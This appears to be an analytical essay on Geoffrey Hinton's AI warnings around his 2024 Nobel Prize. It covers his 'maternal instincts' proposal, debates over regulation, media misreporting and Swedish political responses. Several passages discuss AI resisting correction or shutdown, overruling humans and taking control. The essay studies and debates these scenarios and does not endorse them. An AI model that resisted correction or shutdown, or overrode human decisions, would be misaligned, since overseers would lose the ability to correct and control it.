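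By then Hinton had adopted a more radical idea. On Nobel Minds he had wanted research on "how we remain the bosses". In August 2025 he said companies should give AI "maternal instincts", and later that year he told TMTPost's chairperson, Jany Hejuan Zhao, that "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother". The idea grew out of his Stockholm example of the baby that controls its mother. He explained that she can't bear the sound of crying and that her hormones reward her for looking after the child. Hinton said he had held this view for only a few months, and he expected the heads of technology companies to dislike it because it means people are no longer in charge.

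A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code, so Hinton had to explain why it would keep caring about people. He answered that most mothers would not switch off their maternal instincts, even if doing so made life easier, because they know their child would suffer. Likewise, he argued, an AI that cared about people would not want to stop.

That is a good argument, but an AI that cared about something else would have the same reason to keep its values. Developers would therefore need to make the AI care about people in the right way before it could resist correction. Hinton has not explained how to do that, though he did say that if one AI mother went rogue, only other AI mothers could restrain her. Humans might also be overruled as often as a two-year-old is by a loving mother and, unlike real children, never outgrow it.

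The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects Hinton's whole picture. When Hinton spoke in May 2026 of creating new "beings", Marcus replied that researchers are creating "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this. That seems too quick, because Marcus's objection is about whether the systems experience or comprehend anything, and the agent that protects its website doesn't need experiences to do so. The objection is a bigger problem for the maternal proposal if caring requires feelings, though a system that reliably acted as if it cared might be enough.

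Hinton also complained in May that "nobody's putting much effort" into making AI that cares about people. That was an exaggeration, since Anthropic published its experiments the same month. His complaint about the race between companies is stronger. He compared it to the competition between bands of chimps that, in his account, made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others. He doubts that competing to build the smartest AI will produce kind AI.

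Lichtenberg also reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. Hinton gave no such figure in his official interview or at the banquet, but it fits his remark there that people on both sides were crazy to be certain. An AI could take over without killing everyone, and people could cause extinction by misusing an AI they fully controlled, so the figure should not be read as his estimate of the chance that AI takes control.

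### Are the owners the bigger danger?

When Badawi turned to the economists, one of them, probably Acemoglu, said that Ruvkun had it backwards and that humans, who adapt and learn as groups, were "incredibly underrated". He would therefore worry about the people controlling AI, including those who think they are doing good, before "AI itself turning on us". Another panellist agreed and mentioned misinformation and autonomous weapons, and someone, most likely Robinson, recalled how close the Cuban missile crisis had come to destroying the planet.

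Hinton did not really disagree. He again separated short-term risks from the existential threat and called the short-term risks "much more urgent". He and the economists differ on whether the existential threat is also real. The economists' examples don't settle that, because nuclear weapons don't have goals of their own.

Baker was relaxed even about misuse. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with David Baker*, recorded three days earlier, he said that people could in principle use his protein design methods to do harm and that his field took this seriously. But he added that nature had already produced the 1918 flu and Ebola, and he saw much more potential for good. He may well be right about the balance, but that does little to answer Hinton's worry about engineered viruses. Hinton was afraid of what one person could do, and a single disaster could outweigh the good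 from many useful proteins.

If researchers learn to make AI obey, they reduce the existential threat but worsen the other danger, because whoever gives the orders gains power. Someone who fears the owners most might therefore prefer AI that refuses some orders. Hinton's AI mother would do so, but it would also take the decision away from everyone else.

Hinton and the economists largely agreed about jobs. One of the economists, probably Acemoglu, said that during the early Industrial Revolution some workers' real wages fell to a third of their former level within 20 years, and that things took 90 years to improve. He rejected the idea that the economy adjusts automatically, and he wanted technologists to create new tasks for people instead of merely replacing them. Hinton again expected the gains from hugely increased productivity to go mostly to big companies and the rich, and said the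 wider gap between rich and poor would be "fertile ground for fascism". In September 2025 he said of the same problem, "That's not AI's fault. That is the capitalist system."

They differ on how large the productivity gains will be. Acemoglu argued in a June 2026 interview that automation pays off only when machines do a task significantly better or more cheaply than people, and that the costs of fitting them into a business can cancel the gain. He also said the largest AI companies fit his description of extractive institutions, which concentrate power and wealth instead of spreading them, according to Fortune (2026). His reasons included their concentrated ownership and their capture of regulators.

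### Who will act?

At the press conference two days before Nobel Minds, Hassabis asked for "fast and nimble regulations". According to an AFP report in Business Recorder, he wanted governments to build on existing rules in areas such as health care and transport, watch how the technology developed and adapt quickly. On the programme, Robinson seems to have asked him who had an incentive to regulate, given that governments were only trying to catch up and companies wanted to make money.

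Hassabis agreed that there was a coordination problem. He thought the world had "a few years" to solve it through international cooperation, and that leading researchers and laboratories should demand that cooperation as AGI came closer. His reply was more a hope than an answer to Robinson's question of why companies would want it.

Hinton thought cooperation between countries would depend on the risk. He expected little on lethal autonomous weapons, because the big defence departments were all developing them. But he thought countries would cooperate against an AI takeover because "we're all in the same boat". He said the Chinese Communist Party wants to be in control itself, rather than have an AI in control.

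On weapons, Hinton again pointed to Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. He took this as a sign that European governments "clearly intend to go ahead", but the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the exemption is weak evidence of what those states would accept in a weapons treaty. A week before the programme, the UN General Assembly had voted by 166 to 3 in resolution 79/62 for more talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three against. Governments had by then discussed these weapons at the UN for ten years without agreeing on a treaty, which supports Hinton's pessimism.

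His optimism about takeover is harder to justify. Countries also share the risks of climate change, and in October 2024 he himself said that the will to deal with it was lacking. Takeover differs in that a country that loses control of its own AI is among the victims. But a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control, and fears that a rival will develop such AI first, still has a reason to hurry.

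Some American states have acted without waiting for an international agreement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws go further than voluntary promises, but a company of that size can easily afford the fine, and the reporting rules apply only after an incident has happened.

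The more surprising answer to Robinson came from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

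Companies can want such rules for a selfish reason that Robinson's question left out. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, while a rule that binds all of them sets each one back much less. A less flattering explanation is that large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small rival out of business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. A rule could both slow dangerous work and protect the big companies, so the companies' motives don't settle whether the rule is good.

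Hassabis now sounds warier of regulation. In October 2026 he argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, and said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". But Kanchwala cites a report that a week earlier, at a summit in Dublin, he had warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their safety standards. In 2024 he asked governments to watch and adapt because he thought there were a few years to spare, but if his new forecast is right, they have two or three years before AGI arrives.

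## How did Swedish and international media cover the warnings?

Two news agencies covered the 7 December press conference quite differently. AFP, the French agency, opened with regulation and paired Hinton with Hassabis, under the headline "Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation". The Canadian Press, Canada's national agency, opened with Hinton alone, saying he wished he had thought about safety sooner.

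AFP's headline doesn't quite match what either man says in the report. In the text that GMA Network carried, Hassabis says it is important to regulate AI, but he is mostly concerned with getting the rules right, and he wants them "fast and nimble". Hinton's only quoted remark on regulation is that governments won't regulate themselves on autonomous weapons. The headline is still fair to his general position, because he had told AI Sweden's guests three days earlier that he wanted rules for the largest laboratories. But the report contains very little about the danger that worried him most, machines outsmarting people. It mentions his warning in passing and returns to the subject only in a passage about Elon Musk.

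In that passage, a laureate tells AFP that he has discussed the existential threat with Musk, but AFP identifies the speaker only as "he". The preceding paragraphs are about Hassabis, but Hinton often uses the phrase "existential threat", so the speaker could be either man. The passage is therefore not reliable evidence of Hinton's view of Musk.

The Canadian Press gave Hinton more space. Much of its report, in the version CKPG Today published, covers his Nobel lecture, including how two of his students had shown by 2009 that pre-trained networks recognised fragments of speech slightly better than the best existing methods. It also includes his aside that Sweden may be part of the arms race, which AFP's report leaves out.

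BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, printed Hinton's short banquet speech in full. Its headline says that Hinton "decries" technology companies chasing short-term profits. In the speech, he was describing what happens if such companies create beings more intelligent than people. The line below the headline says he called for "urgent and forceful attention" to AI safety risks, but he used that phrase only for the short-term risks. A hurried reader would not notice that the two lines come from different warnings, though anyone who read on could check them against the speech.

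According to BetaKit, Hinton told the publication in October that the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety. The prize citation mentions only discoveries and inventions in machine learning.

*Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech* (Hemmadi, 2024), a briefing for the Canadian business site The Logic, takes its headline from the speech's last sentence. The briefing covers useful assistants, surveillance, weapons and companies that neglect safety, but leaves out the risk that people might lose control, which was Hinton's reason for mentioning digital beings. Hemmadi's main point is that Hinton was using the prize as "another platform" for his warnings. Hemmadi adds that Hinton had pledged $350,000 of his winnings to "a real-world cause", a charity that works on access to clean water for Indigenous communities. "Real-world"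 makes the dangers of AI sound imaginary, although this may be careless phrasing.

The remark about a platform is accurate, since Hinton had said in October that he hoped the prize would make him more credible. The media were also eager to give him a platform. University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* describes "a torrent of requests to speak to media" before he left for Stockholm, and a flight attendant who announced over the intercom that he was on board.

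### What did he regret?

The clearest error in the coverage concerns Hinton's remark "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier". AFP wrote that he "conceded" this, and presented it as a reference to his fear that AI could speed up the arms race. The Canadian Press quotes the whole sentence, which shows that his wish came from his concern about superintelligence. He called his research possibly "unfortunate" because superintelligence was coming sooner than he had expected. The Canadian Press reports his comments on the arms race separately, as part of what he said about autonomous weapons.

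AFP had reported this accurately two months earlier. *Nobel laureates sound AI alarm*, an AFP report on the October announcement published by Inquirer, quotes Hinton as saying he would do the same again but worries about "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control".

The mistake matters because it moves Hinton's regret from the existential threat to a short-term risk. He regretted that he had started thinking too late about how people could stay in control of superintelligence. He wanted research, whereas someone who regrets helping an arms race might want a weapons treaty. AFP also left out his statement that he would do the same again, so "conceded" makes the remark sound like an admission of guilt, which he had specifically denied. A hurried reporter could easily have joined two remarks from the same morning, and nothing suggests that AFP meant to mislead. Because other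 outlets reprint agency reports, the same sentence reached readers of GMA Network in the Philippines, Business Recorder in Pakistan and the news agency BSS in Bangladesh.

The Canadian Press reported Hinton's forecast that superintelligence "could arrive in the next five to 20 years". "Could" preserves some of his uncertainty, but the report did not include the 50% chance he had given a day earlier in the official interview with Nobel Prize Outreach. The reporters may have dropped the number, or Hinton may not have mentioned it to them.

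Three days before the press conference, Hinton complained that journalists conflate different types of risk. AI Sweden paraphrases the complaint without giving an example, but AFP's version of his regret is a good one. The Canadian Press does this more mildly when it lists his worries, from job losses and fake news to "battle robots and even the end of humanity", as if they were one problem, though it also says that he considers autonomous weapons a short-term danger. Hinton usually raises both kinds of risk together, which makes the distinction harder to keep, and journalists writing only a few hundred words can easily cut the explanation of how they differ.

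### The warnings in later headlines

The speech still drew coverage in July 2025, more than seven months after the banquet, when the British entertainment site LADbible published *‘Godfather of AI’ shared chilling warning to world after winning Nobel prize* (Jones, 2025).

By November 2026 the headlines about Hinton were gloomier. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it* quotes him on AI as a whole. The remark goes further than "unfortunate", the word he used in Stockholm, but is compatible with his statement that he would do the same again.

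In Denmark, the tabloid B.T. went much further. The headline of *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) attributes to Hinton a warning that AI will kill us in three years. The occasion was an informal AI summit at which he was to address EU leaders. The photo caption is more restrained, quoting him as saying that these things will become smarter than people and that we really need to worry. If the headline reports his view accurately, Hinton had changed his mind considerably since December 2024, when he called people who were sure of an AI takeover "crazy".

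### Coverage and comment in Sweden

The Swedish broadcaster SVT interviewed Hinton at the banquet, on the evening of his speech. The interview focused on his character. He told SVT's Victoria Dyring why he is used to being the "only one in the room being right" and how he deals with other people's opinions, according to the Nobel Prize website's *Geoffrey Hinton*. SVT also covered his warnings by co-producing Nobel Minds, where Hinton and other laureates argued about them.

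It is unclear how Swedish newspapers covered Hinton. A search by name for December 2024 articles about him in Dagens Nyheter, Svenska Dagbladet, Aftonbladet and the technology magazine Ny Teknik found none, but it used an index that favours English. The search also left out Expressen, the news agency TT and the public radio broadcaster Sveriges Radio. The papers may well have covered him at length.

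AI Sweden's account of its event gives some idea of what interested Swedish decision-makers. It opens with Hinton's amazement at how fast AI has developed. When an audience member asked how companies can plan while the technology keeps changing, he joked, "you're complaining that we keep doing new things", then told them to expect their profits from a product over a few years instead of 20. A short paragraph on safety follows. AI Sweden highlights no remarks about danger from the panel that came next. Amy Loutfi, a computer scientist, spoke about supporting researchers, and Anton Osika, co-founder of the Swedish AI company Lovable, said the bottleneck was solving real problems rather than creating better AI. This emphasis is unsurprising because AI Sweden exists to promote the use of AI, but the audience had more influence than most over what Sweden would do.

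Swedish schools had material on the risks before Hinton arrived. The Nobel Prize Museum's *Fysikpriset 2024* (2024), an October set of slides for teachers, explains the visible and hidden units of a Boltzmann machine and says that astronomers use machine learning to look for planets around other stars. It then asks whether AI, besides providing valuable tools, could also be a threat to human values. This is much broader than Hinton's question of whether people will stay in control, and a class could spend the whole lesson on surveillance or fake videos without discussing his. The next slide quotes Hinton, but only his remark that he doesn't really know what field he is in.

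Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, was already prominent in Sweden for warning about the existential threat from AI. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, he dates his sense of urgency to early 2023, when he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and realised that the crucial transition might be years rather than decades away. Hinton began warning the public at about the same time.

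In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, a talk in Lund five months after the Nobel ceremony, Häggström (2025) calls AI the greatest and most urgent of the questions that will decide humanity's fate. He does not name Hinton, though both men cite Alan Turing's early warning. Hinton worries that AI will take control, and Häggström adds that people may give it away. His example is chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's program Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a form of the game in which human players could consult a program. For years, a human with a program beat a program alone. By the late 2010s the best strategy was simply to follow the program, and interest in this form of chess collapsed. Häggström expects companies and public bodies to remove people from decisions in the same way, because those that keep them will lose to competitors.

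This is easier in chess than it will be elsewhere, because every game has a result and everyone can see when the human player has become a burden. A government agency may not know for years whether an AI system made better decisions than its staff. That could slow the process down, but it could also keep anyone from noticing a bad handover in time.

Häggström also questions the milestone in forecasts like Hinton's, which is the point when AI surpasses people in general. He is more concerned with when AI becomes good enough at the skills needed to take power, such as language and programming. It could reach that point while still unable to tie a shoelace, so the danger could arrive earlier. He wants an emergency brake on the most powerful systems, whereas Hinton did not call for a halt in his banquet speech. *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026),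 first published in the magazine Opulens, repeats the case for a wider Swedish audience.

In his talk, Häggström refers to polls in which people seem to oppose the creation of superhuman AI, but he does not say that the polls were Swedish or connect them with Hinton. Showing that Hinton's visit changed opinion in Sweden would require polls that asked Swedes the same question before and after it. Even then, Hinton might not be the cause of any change, because Häggström and others were making similar arguments at the time.

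### The AI Commission and parliament

The government's AI Commission delivered its roadmap on 26 November 2024, eight days before Hinton's first event in Stockholm, so it could not have responded to what he said there. The commission's main concern was that Sweden was falling behind, and the roadmap cites the country's drop from 17th to 25th place in an international AI index in one year. Its 75 proposals cover areas such as electricity, computing power, data and education.

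The introduction to AI-kommissionen (2025) mentions both the prizes and the existential threat. It calls the physics and chemistry prizes a telling illustration of progress in AI. It credits all three chemistry laureates with developing AI models, although Baker's half of the prize was for work that did not use machine learning. A paragraph later, it says that "some" people worry about their jobs, or about AI developing a will of its own that could threaten human existence. It doesn't mention there that one of the laureates it has just praised is among them. It responds that the future is in our own hands and that the question is what we want the change to lead to. That is a reasonable reply to someone worried about jobs, but it doesn't address Hinton's worry that people may lose control of the future.

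Two of the commission's members led organisations that hosted Hinton in December. Martin Svensson is managing director of AI Sweden, and Sylvia Schwaag Serger, who interviewed Hinton herself, is president of IVA. His arguments could therefore directly reach people who advise the government. But the version of the report that the commission published in February 2025 mainly added a required impact assessment to the existing roadmap, so it is unlikely to show his influence. In the debate that followed, the Young Academy of Sweden objected that the proposals risked stifling what has given AI its strength. Hinton may have come up elsewhere in that debate.

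The best evidence of a political effect is a motion from the 2025/26 parliamentary year. In *För en säker och hållbar AI*, Ali Elmi and two other Green Party members write that researchers such as Hinton and the Swedish-American physicist Max Tegmark warn of serious risks, which they consider too great for current law to handle. The motion doesn't mention the prize or the visit, and Hinton was famous for his warnings before either. At most it shows that three members of parliament thought his name would help their case. Another motion from the same year suggests that his main worry had not spread to everyone interested in AI. *Inrättande av ett särskilt AI-utskott*, submitted by the Sweden Democrat Söder alone, proposes a parliamentary committee on AI and lists threats to privacy, jobs, cybersecurity and democracy, but not loss of control.

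The Green motion calls for independent safety testing of the most powerful AI systems, on the grounds that aircraft may not fly without it. According to the motion, the EU's AI Act often lets companies assess their own high-risk systems. The motion also calls for a robust off-switch on every AI system, comparable to the safety systems of nuclear power plants. Hinton, however, fears that a sufficiently intelligent AI would resist being shut down, which a reactor has no reason to do.
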